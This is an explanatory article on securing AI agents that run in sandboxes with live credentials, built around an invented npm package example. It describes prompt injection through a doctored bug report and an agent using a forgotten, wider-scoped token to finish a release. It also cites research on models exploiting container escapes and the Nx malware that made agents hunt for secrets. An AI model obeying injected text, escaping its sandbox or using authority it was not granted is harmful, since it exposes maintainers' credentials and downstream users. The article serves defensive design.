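# Running AI agents in sandboxed containers with live credentials and deployment tools

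## What an agent run consists of and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or reading a file. The software executes it, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. An agent run is one task carried out this way. Some agents work on their user's computer, while others run in the cloud, in a container that a provider starts for the task and removes when it ends.

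The container usually serves as a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent's commands run. A good sandbox stops the agent's code from damaging the host machine or reading another customer's files. But many agents also have keys to outside services and tools for publishing software or changing websites, and they can do lasting damage with these without leaving the container.

### An invented example

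In this invented example, a small company maintains harbour-dates, a JavaScript package that formats dates, and releases it on npm, the public registry where developers download JavaScript packages. A user reports that the package gets leap years wrong. A maintainer asks an agent to fix the bug, install the package's dependencies (other people's packages that it relies on), run the tests, publish the new version to npm and update the documentation site.

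The run needs four credentials, which are keys, passwords or tokens that make an outside service accept a request. One is for GitHub, the site where the company stores its source code.

| Credential | What the run uses it for | What a stranger could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Sending requests to the language model | Use the model at the company's expense |
| GitHub token | Reading the code and saving the repair | Read or alter the code, as far as the token's permissions go |
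| npm publishing token | Releasing the new version | Release a different version under the company's name |
| Hosting token | Uploading the documentation | Replace the public site |

### From the job to the outside services

In this setup, a job on a build service starts the run. The job is a short configuration that specifies which container to start, how much memory it can use and which credentials it receives.

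A container is a group of processes that has its own files and programs but uses the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. On Linux, the container's image can hold files and programs from any Linux distribution, while the kernel comes from the host, according to *Amazon ECS task definition differences for Fargate* from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A serverless container is one that a cloud provider starts on demand, on machines the customer does not manage. With Fargate, AWS's version, the customer specifies processor, memory, network rules and permissions, and AWS manages the machines. Each Fargate task has its own isolation boundary and shares no kernel, memory or network interface with another task, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Fargate?*. Because that boundary surrounds the whole task, it separates the harbour-dates run from other customers' jobs but does not stop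 a test script from reading a password in the same container.

Once the container is up, the agent loop begins. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. A single turn can include hundreds of calls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits that a harness sets in production, which cover steps, cost, time and how many levels deep agents may start other agents.

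For security, the step to watch is appending tool output to the prompt. In Bolin's worked example, the model calls a tool to read a README file, and the file's text goes into the next prompt alongside the user's request. Every bug report, web page and error message that a tool returns is added in the same way.

The agent does most of the harbour-dates work through the shell, the program that takes typed commands. Codex gives its model a shell tool whose parameters include a command, a working folder and a time limit. Few tools are broader, because the model can use it to run any program installed in the container, including the one that publishes to npm.

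A tool server is narrower. It is a program that offers the agent named operations and performs them on request. The documentation host in the example might offer one named "update_site". Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format whose main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Under that month's specification, the agent's software requests a list of tools from the server, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The model then picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The specification strongly recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

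Tool servers may also run outside the agent's sandbox. Bolin explains that Codex's own sandbox covers only its shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails. Anyone relying on an agent described as "sandboxed" should check which of its tools the sandbox covers.

A command or tool server acts on an outside service by presenting a credential, very often a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define this as a token that anyone who holds it can use, without proving that they also hold a cryptographic key. If npm receives a valid bearer token, nothing in it shows whether the maintainer's agent or a thief sent it. A stolen copy keeps working after the container is deleted, until the token expires or someone revokes it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, lists this kind of replay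 as a separate threat from manipulation of the agent.

The model provider, GitHub, npm and the hosting company are the services at the far end that act on the requests. A deployment tool is any command, API (a service's interface for other programs) or tool server that releases a package, uploads public content or changes a live service. The harbour-dates run has two obvious deployment tools, the npm publishing command and the documentation upload. Saving code to GitHub may be another, if the company automatically releases whatever reaches the main branch.

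### Four causes of harm

In a prompt injection, an agent follows text in material it reads as if the text were an instruction from its user. In the example, the leap-year bug report ends with an instruction for any AI assistant to copy its settings into the documentation, and the agent does so. Because the agent has tools, the result is a wrong action rather than the wrong answer a plain chatbot would give. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) points out that the damage grows when permissions are broader or last longer than the task needs. Hostile instructions can also be in a tool's description, which the model reads to decide when to call the tool. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, cites demonstrations of this against widely used MCP clients.

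*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) says a model can't just ignore such text because the input it receives does not separate instructions from data. That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI's interface labels messages with a role, which Bolin describes as an indication of how much weight the content should have. But a model can still act on text that should have counted for little. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues judge from earlier benchmarks that no published defence fully prevents injection. They work for a company that has its own credential vault, which they concede does not solve the problem.

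A malicious dependency can do harm even when the agent makes every choice correctly. Suppose an attacker has taken over a testing library that harbour-dates relies on. When the tests load the library, its code reads the npm token from the container's environment and sends it to the attacker. A human developer who ran those tests with the token in their environment would have lost it too.

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes a "benign failure" category, which covers model error, hallucination and feedback loops. An example here is an agent that builds the documentation into one folder but uploads a different, empty one, leaving the public site blank.

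It is harder to define when an agent has exceeded its instructions to finish its task. For example, npm rejects a release because the token has expired, so the agent finds an older token with wider rights in a forgotten settings file and publishes with that. Nobody tricked the agent and it got no facts wrong, but the maintainer did not want the release published that way. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that an agent should infer helpful steps but should not invent new authority. The survey also acknowledges that this rule is difficult to apply, because many useful tasks require the agent to interpret an ambiguous request. In this example, the maintainer never said which tokens were off limits, and few people would think to do so.

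The causes need different defences. A perfect filter for injected text would have stopped the doctored bug report but not the hijacked library, the blank site or the borrowed token.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for part of this problem. It means a program with its own authority that someone else induces to use that authority for them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at a time-sharing company called Tymshare. A compiler there (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep statistics on its use. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the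 compiler overwrote the billing records.

No component had malfunctioned. Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one applied to which file. He proposed using capabilities, each of which is a single object that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write to it.

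*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) carries the idea over to agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource. The agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

An employee without access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it supplies the list. The natural fix is to check the user's permissions instead of the agent's.

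That repair fails on the doctored bug report. The maintainer started the run and is allowed to change the documentation, so the test passes. The formula does not include the stranger whose text redirected the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* uses the term in a wider sense that fits this case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a request through an accounts system. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages asks for a payment. The agent forwards the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, without telling it that the job was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the request. The service at the end of the chain can verify who is calling it, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

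Capabilities would have helped only in part, if *The Stochastic Deputy* is right. The paper argues that the classic remedies assume a deputy that can reliably tell instructions from data, which a language model cannot do. An agent that properly holds the capability to publish harbour-dates may still use it at the wrong person's suggestion. The paper concludes that no security argument should depend on the deputy behaving correctly, and that designers should take the authority out of its reach. This is difficult for harbour-dates because publishing is part of the job, so an agent that cannot trigger a release cannot finish its task.

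### Isolation and authority

Isolation limits which files, processes and network addresses code can reach, while credentials determine what it can do in outside services. The two need to be examined separately because a company can greatly improve one without changing the other.

Suppose the harbour-dates agent runs in a flawless sandbox and publishes a broken version. npm accepts it because the token is valid, and other people's software starts to download it. Nothing escaped the sandbox, since the release went out by the route the company built for releases. Now suppose the container is leaky but there are no credentials in or near it. Hostile code may reach the host machine, which is serious for its owner, but npm will still reject a release from there.

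If a credential is kept inside the sandbox, a failure of isolation also gives an attacker the authority that the credential carries. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of the company's hosted agent service in which the harness, session log and sandbox shared one container. Code written by the model ran alongside the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to convince the model to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could then start new sessions without restrictions. The engineers considered using tokens with narrower permissions but thought this would not be enough, because it relies on a guess about what the model cannot do with such a token, and models keep improving. They instead moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

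Hiding the secret from an agent does not change what the agent is permitted to do. Kenney and colleagues note that an agent that holds no secret can still invoke a destructive operation it is authorised to use. They scored the risks before and after adding their vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with more rights than it needs fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are a vendor's judgements about its own product, not measurements, but the small drop in the second score is easier to believe because it does not flatter the product.

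Podala Narasimha, drawing on the programmer Simon Willison and on a rule from Meta, argues that serious harm usually requires three things in the same session: the agent reads untrusted input, it can access confidential data or use special privileges, and it can send information out or change something. The paper is a design argument and reports no measured results. The harbour-dates run has all three. The agent reads strangers' bug reports and installs strangers' code, it holds four credentials, and its purpose is to publish. Removing any one of the three would sharply limit what a successful injection could do. It might not have stopped the documentation site from going blank, because untrusted input played no part in that failure.

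## Isolating the agent process and its tool servers

The harbour-dates agent has to execute third-party code to install the dependencies or run the tests. If any of that code is hostile, the damage it can do on the machine depends on the sandbox, a term people use for boundaries of very different strength.

The boundaries differ mainly in what happens to a system call, a program's request to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, backed by tens of millions of lines of kernel code, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026).

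### How a system call travels

Suppose one of the tests opens a file. In an ordinary container, the system call goes to the host's kernel, which applies three mechanisms. Namespaces give the process its own view of the process list, file tree and network interfaces, so a path leads to the container's files and not the host's. Cgroups cap the container's processor time, memory and number of processes. Seccomp filters system calls by type, and Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 types. The host kernel then opens the file with the same code it uses for every other container on the machine.

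An attacker therefore needs only one exploitable bug in a system call that the filter permits. Namespaces hide the host's files but don't protect against a flaw in the kernel that implements them. Cgroups stop a runaway process from using up resources that other processes need, but they don't protect against kernel flaws either.

The software that sets up the container can fail too. According to shayon.dev, a January 2024 bug in runc, the program that starts most Linux containers, left a handle to the host's file system open when runc gave control to the container. Code inside could reach host files even though its namespaces were intact. Three more runc bugs in 2025 let containers write to protected paths on the host. Each time, the fix was a newer version of runc, which has to be installed on every host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain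 et al., 2026), a study conducted with the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models can identify and exploit weaknesses planted in container sandboxes. The study did not cover hypervisor escape.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program in the Go language that intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself. When a process asks for its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a private table and the host kernel receives no call at all. For work that the Sentry's own restrictions rule out, including access to host files, it turns to a companion process called the Gofer, which has slightly more access. The Sentry still needs the host for some things, but it can make only about 70 kinds of host call, by shayon.dev's count.

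To get out, an attacker has to take over the Sentry and then break into the host through those few remaining calls. According to gVisor's documentation, the two kernels share no code, so a single Linux bug does not compromise both, and Go prevents the memory errors behind the largest class of kernel vulnerabilities. The Sentry has still had vulnerabilities of its own. It also has to imitate Linux from scratch, and a program that depends on a feature the Sentry lacks will fail. gVisor does not stop attacks that infer secrets from the processor's timing, because sandboxed code still runs directly on the processor.

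A microVM gives each sandbox a real Linux kernel inside a small virtual machine. The test's request goes to this guest kernel, which finds the file on a virtual disk and sends the host a much simpler request to read a block of that disk. Two pieces of host software handle this simpler request. The hypervisor, part of the host kernel (KVM on Linux), uses the processor's virtualisation features to confine the guest to its own memory. The virtual machine monitor, a program on the host, imitates the disk and the network card. Hostile code that has taken over the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in one of these or in the processor to reach the host.

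AWS built the Firecracker monitor for this purpose. *Firecracker*, a 2020 paper, explains that the engineers kept KVM but replaced QEMU, an older emulator with more than 1.4 million lines of code. According to AWS, Firecracker's only devices are a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Leaving out other devices reduces the amount of code that a hostile guest can attack. Kata Containers works with ordinary container tooling but runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine, and it supports several monitors.

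Most writers rank the three in this order, from weakest to strongest. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), for instance, chose Firecracker as the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. *SideKernel* (2026) accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers but warns that the strength of isolation also depends on the implementation and the attack. For harbour-dates, the ranking matters for protecting the host and other customers, but much less for protecting a token in the container's environment, because the test library can read the token under all three. The flaws in AgentCore, AWS's hosted service for agents, left credentials reachable without a breach of the microVM.

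### What the stronger boundaries cost

AWS reports that Firecracker, which boots a kernel for every run, starts in under 125 milliseconds on AWS i3.metal servers. The rest of the preparation can easily take longer. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains and evaluates its agents. A single installation of some 160 machines runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. When the platform downloaded complete container images before starting, the work took 1.7 times as long as when it fetched data on demand. Most of the downloaded data went unused, because the sampled sandboxes read between 4 and 13 per cent of their images. *SpecBox* (2026) points out that tool servers add another delay, because even when a microVM starts in milliseconds, the agent still has to connect to its MCP servers and ask what they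 offer.

A microVM's memory overhead is larger than the headline figure suggests. *Firecracker* puts it at under 5 MB per container, which is small compared with the agent's own needs. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured those at about 50 MB for an idle container and 200 MB at peak. But Huang and colleagues have run at least 3,200 containers on one machine and only 800 microVMs. They found that the host and guest often keep separate copies of the same file data, and that a guest holds on to memory it has finished using unless something makes it report the free pages. A mechanism that returns this memory cut consumption by 21.2 per cent. The four-to-one ratio is only a rough guide, because both numbers are loads the platform has carried rather than its limits, and the two kinds of sandbox often do different work.

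The speed results do not follow the ranking. In *ParaCell*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed one of the simplest system calls on an AMD server. It took 96 nanoseconds in a Kata-style virtual machine and 404 in an ordinary container. The container was slower because the researchers had turned on the kernel's protections against processor side channels, reasoning that the virtual machines already had them at their boundary with the host. Leaving those protections off would make the container faster but less secure. The virtual machine was up to 50 per cent slower on programs that access scattered locations in a large memory.

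*Caging the Agents* (2026) gives approximate figures for gVisor's overhead on agents in a healthcare company's cluster. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence took 20 to 40 per cent longer. Neither delay mattered much, because the agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from the model. The file overhead would affect Harbour-dates more, because installing JavaScript packages means handling thousands of small files, but it would probably still spend most of its time waiting for the model and the tests.

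Ordinary containers also reduce performance. *Sandlock* (2026) ran the Redis database on a desktop Linux machine and found that Docker reached about 76 per cent of the bare machine's throughput, with the slowest one per cent of requests taking roughly three times as long. The paper promotes a lighter alternative to Docker, so there was a reason to choose a test that Docker does badly on. Containers slow one another down as well. In *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), a program's memory operations slowed under both runc and gVisor as up to seven busy neighbours started, while a Firecracker guest was slower just after its own start and then unaffected by its neighbours.

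MicroVMs are awkward for a company that rents virtual machines and wants to start its own inside them, because every exit from the inner machine must also pass through the provider's hypervisor. Wu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this nesting increased container start-up time by 114 per cent and cut the throughput of some input-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3. Their runtime finished agent tasks about 25 per cent faster than nested Kata-style containers, but only 1 per cent faster when those containers managed memory in 2 MB blocks instead of 4 KB ones. The larger blocks used 23.3 per cent more memory on average in their traces of a coding agent, so an operator can recover most of the speed by using more memory. gVisor's default mode needs no virtualisation support, which makes it the simpler choice on rented machines.

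### Which boundary the providers use

Most companies will choose a service that comes with a boundary rather than choose a monitor themselves. *SideKernel* reports that Fargate and Lambda, AWS's service for short functions, both use Firecracker, as do E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two services that sell sandboxes for agents. Northflank's *firecracker vs cloud hypervisor* says the company's own platform mainly uses Kata with a monitor called Cloud Hypervisor. Docker launched a sandbox product in April 2026, and its *Why MicroVMs* (2026) says each agent session gets its own microVM under a monitor that Docker wrote to run on macOS, Windows and Linux. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the boundary depends on a setting, and Podala Narasimha lists what Google's and Microsoft's managed versions offer.

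| Service | Boundary around the customer's code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Fargate and Lambda | Firecracker microVM | *SideKernel* |
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | *SideKernel*, Ghosh |
| Vercel Sandbox | Firecracker microVM | *SideKernel* |
| Northflank | Kata with Cloud Hypervisor; Firecracker or gVisor for some workloads | Northflank |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM with Docker's own monitor | Docker |
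| Google Kubernetes Engine | gVisor, if the customer selects it | Podala Narasimha |
| Azure Kubernetes Service | Kata, if the customer selects it | Podala Narasimha |

The entries for E2B and Vercel are based on papers from outside those companies, so a buyer should ask each company for its own statement. Vendors' claims also need checking. Docker, for example, says its microVMs involve no trade-off in speed but gives no start-up times.

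On developers' laptops, agents often run with lighter isolation. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and OpenAI's Codex use operating system permission rules to limit which files and network addresses a command can reach, without a separate kernel. According to shayon.dev, this suits a helpful agent that is sometimes careless, but a determined attacker could probably get past it. Such rules are useful inside a cloud container, but they should not be the only barrier between strangers' code and a shared host.

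### A hardened configuration, line by line

One careless setting can easily weaken a strong boundary. shayon.dev describes developers who turn on Docker's privileged mode because they need a single extra permission inside a container. That mode also removes the seccomp filter and device restrictions, so the container can end up weaker than an ordinary one. Coding agents often run into this problem because many projects build and start their own containers during tests. Docker addresses it by giving each microVM a private copy of the Docker service. gVisor can also run Docker inside a sandbox.

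A pod is the unit in which Kubernetes starts one or more containers together. The pod specification below adapts Podala Narasimha's example for generated code to harbour-dates.

```yaml
spec:
  runtimeClassName: gvisor
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 3600
  restartPolicy: Never
  containers:
  - name: commands
    image: registry.example/node-build@sha256:<digest>
    env:
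    - {name: HOME, value: /work}
    - {name: TMPDIR, value: /work}
    securityContext:
      runAsNonRoot: true
      runAsUser: 1000
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
      seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
    resources:
      limits: {cpu: "2", memory: 2Gi, ephemeral-storage: 4Gi}
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: work, mountPath: /work}
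  volumes:
  - name: work
    emptyDir: {sizeLimit: 3Gi}
```

The `runtimeClassName` line selects gVisor. If someone deletes it, the pod still starts, but as an ordinary container on a shared kernel, and the agent's output won't show the change.

Kubernetes normally places a token for its API in every pod's file system, where any program in the pod can read it. The harbour-dates commands don't need the Kubernetes API, so the token could only help an attacker. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` keeps the token out of the pod.

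The next two lines end the run after an hour and prevent a restart. This limits the cost of an agent stuck in a loop and the time a hostile background process has to do harm.

The image line names a digest, a hash of the image's exact contents. If it used a label such as "latest" instead, whoever controls the registry could substitute a different image between runs. Pinning the image to a digest does not make its contents safe, and any known vulnerabilities stay in it, so somebody has to rebuild the image and update the digest regularly.

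`runAsNonRoot` and `runAsUser` make the commands run as an ordinary user. In an ordinary container, root is often the same user as root on the host, which makes an escape far worse. This matters less under gVisor. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, run an agent as root and point out that root there has no special power over the host. The settings still protect root-owned files inside the container, and they become important if the runtime line is missing.

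`allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` stops a program from gaining more rights than the process that started it. Dropping all capabilities removes the individual powers Linux gives root, such as reconfiguring the network or mounting a disk, none of which a JavaScript test suite needs. The seccomp line applies the runtime's standard system call filter, which a Kubernetes container may otherwise run without.

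A read-only root filesystem prevents code from replacing the programs in the image. For example, a hijacked library can't swap the `npm` command for a doctored copy that the agent later uses. But installing packages requires somewhere to write, so the last lines create an empty folder for the project, the package cache and temporary files. Kubernetes deletes the folder along with the pod. Hostile code can still change anything in `/work`, including the source that the agent is about to release.

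The resource limits cap processor time, memory and disk space. They protect other work on the machine and also reveal problems. For example, a date-formatting package that suddenly needs 2 GB of memory is worth investigating.

All of this depends on someone including the lines every time. Podala Narasimha therefore sets a rule for the whole part of the cluster where sandboxes run, so Kubernetes rejects any pod that requests privileged mode or direct access to the host's folders. The configuration also leaves the network open, and shayon.dev warns that code that cannot escape the kernel can still send out every secret it can read.

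### What outlives the run

Serverless containers can carry data over from one run to the next, depending on the platform, though people tend to assume they don't. Starting a new container takes time, so many services keep a used one ready for the next job. Huang and colleagues reuse containers this way for short calculations, followed by a clean-up that they describe as "best-effort". They rate this option lowest of their four for isolation and do not offer it for long tasks that change files.

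Docker's *Architecture* explains that its sandboxes persist until the user removes them, and that packages and files stay in place when the agent stops. This is convenient for a developer who returns to the same project each day. For harbour-dates, however, a hijacked library could alter the package cache on Monday and affect a release on Friday, even after the maintainers had removed the library from the project. Most containers in DeepSeek's sample were short-lived, with a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes, but one in a hundred lasted more than three hours.

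It is safest to give each run its own sandbox and never share one between users. Snapshots make this practical. The platform boots a virtual machine once, installs the dependencies, saves its memory and disk, and then restores copies in milliseconds. Every copy contains whatever was in memory when the snapshot was taken. Operators may want to save the machine after the agent has logged in to its tool servers, because logging in is slow, but then each copy starts with the same live session. The copies can also start with the same random-number state, which is dangerous for any program that generates keys. Operators should take the snapshot before any secrets enter the machine and refresh the random-number state after restoring each copy.

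Shared storage connects runs that are otherwise separate. If two projects share a writable package cache, a run in the less careful project can write a file that the other project then installs. Huang and colleagues avoid this by sharing only read-only layers and giving each sandbox a private layer on top for its changes. A company can do the same with its package cache by letting a trusted job fill it and giving agent runs read-only access.

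The agent's work is the hardest leftover to deal with, because the company wants to keep it. A file that is harmless in the sandbox may run as a program when someone uses it outside. The harbour-dates agent could change the test script in `package.json`, the project's settings file, and a maintainer who then ran the tests on a laptop would execute the new script with a developer's full access. Files that set what GitHub runs after each change are riskier still, since GitHub can run the commands without anyone typing them.

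Ghosh's defence runs each job in a Firecracker machine that receives a copy of the project without its version history or credential files. The changes come back as a patch, and a separate program on the host decides on every file before writing any of them to the real project. Sensitive files need explicit consent. Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed and that random-input tests of the parsers produced nine findings, all of which he fixed. He also notes that the first version runs without Firecracker's jailer, which confines the monitor itself, and that an intact record does not prove the changes were correct or benign, so a person still has to read the patch.

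The protection can easily lapse. In an example from Perot and Chen, they build the container image for a possibly "fishy" web browser project inside gVisor, import it into the host's ordinary Docker service, and start it under gVisor again. The second use of gVisor protects them as much as the first. Anyone who later started the image with Docker's defaults would run the suspicious code directly on the host's kernel.

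### Where to put the agent and its tool servers

If the harbour-dates run uses separate tool servers for GitHub, npm and the documentation host, the company has to decide which of them share a container with the harness and the shell commands. The table compares three arrangements.

| | Everything in one container | Agent outside, only its commands sandboxed | Each tool server in its own container |
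|---|---|---|---|
| What a hijacked test library can read | All four credentials | The project files | The project files |
| What a hostile documentation server can read | All four credentials | Often everything the harness holds | The hosting token |
| What an agent can do after a doctored bug report | Publish, or hand over the credentials | Publish through the tool server | Publish through the tool server |
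| Extra work for the company | Very little | A separate home for the harness | An identity and network rules for each server |

Putting everything in one container is the easiest arrangement to build, and Anthropic's hosted agent service began that way before its engineers moved the credentials out. The arrangement is weak partly because child processes can inherit credentials. Developers often store tokens in environment variables, which are named settings attached to a process. On Linux, a child process receives a copy of its parent's variables unless the parent supplies a different list. Many MCP servers run as child processes of the agent's software because that requires no network setup. A server that only needs to upload documentation can therefore receive the npm token, the GitHub token and the model key when it starts.

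Some client software now passes only a short list of harmless environment variables, and any harness should do the same. This only partly protects the secrets, because a Linux process can usually read the environment of another process running as the same user and open the same settings files. Separating the secrets properly requires at least different users, and preferably different containers.

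When the agent runs outside the sandbox, the harness and its credentials stay on a machine that never runs the project's code. The harness sends each command to the sandbox and receives the output. The publishing token is never in the sandbox, so the hijacked test library can't find it there. But the tool servers, which are also third-party software, now run beside the harness on the trusted side, so a malicious one doesn't need to escape the sandbox. Codex works this way, as Bolin's account of its shell-only sandbox shows.

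Running `npm publish` on a project folder can execute scripts named in the folder's `package.json`. If a tool server outside the sandbox publishes a folder the agent has edited, the agent's code can run in the same environment as the npm token. The company can avoid this by building the archive inside the sandbox and having the outside server upload only that file, with scripts turned off.

The third arrangement gives every tool server its own container and credential. Podala Narasimha recommends a separate Kubernetes identity for each agent and each class of tool server, and gives the agent no direct route to the systems the tool servers control. If the documentation server is hostile, the attacker gains access to the documentation site but needs a separate attack to reach npm. Perot and Chen demonstrate the same separation by running an agent's browser, web crawler and code runner in separate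 gVisor containers.

Containers in one Kubernetes pod share the pod's identity, and containers in one Fargate task share the task's role and kernel, so the company has to run the tool servers as separate pods or tasks to give them separate identities. The servers must also authenticate their callers. Perot and Chen switched off authentication on one of their agents to keep the demonstration short, and they warn readers not to copy that setting. In a real deployment, a hijacked test library that could reach an unauthenticated publishing server could request a release without stealing a token.

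For a company as small as the one behind harbour-dates, running four separate services for a small bug fix may be too much. A reasonable compromise is to keep the harness outside the sandbox, run all commands in a fresh gVisor or microVM sandbox, and give only the publishing server its own container, since a bad release does the most harm and is the hardest to undo. gVisor's *Security Model* cautions that an attacker doesn't need to escape the sandbox if a service they can reach will do the work for them, and the agent has to be able to reach the publishing server.

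## Supplying credentials while the agent runs

The harbour-dates run uses its credentials at different times. The harness sends the model key with every request, but the run doesn't use the npm token until its last minute or so. If the job puts all four credentials in the container at the start, a hijacked test library can read the npm token long before the release.

Operators have five common ways to supply a credential:

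| Method | Who can read the credential | For how long | Where copies can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The process that receives it, its child processes and usually anything running as the same user | Until the last of those processes exits | Model context, session logs, saved settings |
| Mounted file | Any process with permission to open the file | Until someone removes the file | Model context, generated code, commits |
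| Role credential from a metadata endpoint | Any code that can reach the endpoint | Each credential expires, but the endpoint supplies another | Wherever a program saved the endpoint's reply |
| Secret present only during setup | Setup scripts and the packages they install | Until setup ends, if the clean-up works | Settings files, caches, snapshots, background processes |
| Credential proxy | The proxy and other programs outside the sandbox with access to its store | Never, inside the sandbox | The proxy's cache, or a response that repeats the key |

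### Environment variables and mounted files

A token in an environment variable passes to the agent's child processes. Each process keeps its copy until it exits, and the operator can't withdraw it sooner.

A credential can leak without an attacker. If a release fails, the agent may print its environment variables to check whether the token is there. The token then goes to the model provider in the next prompt, and usually into the session log.

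Putting a token directly in a command creates more copies of it. Docker's *Manage credentials*, the documentation for its agent sandboxes, warns that a secret typed into a command ends up in the shell's history and the list of running processes. Typing the name of an environment variable instead keeps the value out of the history but not the process list, because the shell fills in the value before it starts the program. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* says that AgentCore also copies input commands to the customer's logs. AWS recommends these logs as an audit trail, but anyone who can read them can also read any token in a command.

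Some coding agents save approved commands to a settings file so that the user doesn't have to approve them again. If one of those commands contains a token, committing the file to a public repository publishes the token.

A mounted file is a file that the platform places in the container at startup. Unlike an environment variable, it lets the operator replace the token during the run and use file permissions to limit who reads it. For example, a tool server can read the npm token without exposing it to tests that run as a different user. This works only if the platform enforces the permissions. On AgentCore's persistent file systems, `chmod` appears to work, but AWS explains that every access check succeeds because the agent is the only user in the microVM.

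Agents can also easily read credentials stored in files during ordinary work. Developers often keep keys in a file named `.env` to keep them out of the source code. An agent writing code for an outside service opens this file to find the names of the keys, which also brings their values into the model's context. From there the values can end up in generated settings, tests and commits, according to a July 2026 analysis by Docker that @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策* summarises. The same article cites GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, which found that code written with AI help leaks secrets at about twice the rate of other code. This doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since people may use it more for work that involves keys.

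Attackers have used agents to search for such files. In August 2025, somebody published a malicious version of Nx, an open-source build system, on npm. Its install script looked for coding agents that were signed in on the developer's machine and had them list files likely to contain keys or cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded the files to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts. GitGuardian counted 2,349 secrets from 1,079 compromised repositories. According to @IT, Docker explains that a local agent has all of the developer's access and cannot switch to an identity with less access.

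NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, advises against sharing secrets with an agent through environment variables. Its *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends injecting them instead and limiting the sandbox's lifetime so that secrets don't accumulate. It lists both measures as recommended, and only network limits and blocking certain file writes as mandatory. This ranking makes sense if the network limits are good, because an attacker who can read a token still has to send it out of the sandbox.

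### Role credentials from a metadata endpoint

A company can avoid storing a credential for its own cloud account in the job's configuration by assigning the workload a role, which is a named set of permissions. Any program inside the workload can then request credentials for that role from a metadata endpoint, which is a local network address. These credentials are temporary, so a stolen one soon expires.

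The endpoint can't distinguish the agent from other programs in the same machine. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code inside the microVM can obtain the role's credentials from it, whichever network mode the customer chose. Expiry helps less while hostile code is still running. On AgentCore's managed instances, for example, AWS refreshes the credentials periodically, and a background process can collect each new set.

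A newer version of the endpoint protects against most forged-request attacks, in which an outsider tricks a web application into fetching an address for them. It requires the caller to first obtain a session token, using a kind of request that these attacks usually cannot make. Trend Micro recommends requiring the newer version, but notes that code running inside the microVM can still get the credentials.

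The main defence is therefore to give the role very few permissions. AWS gives an example that allows a workload only to read and write files in one storage bucket. It also advises that the role should never have more privileges than the people who can start the agent, which prevents the simple confused deputy that the formula in the first section describes. The permissions that AgentCore's command-line tool generates are much broader, and AWS says they are for development and testing and are unsuitable for production.

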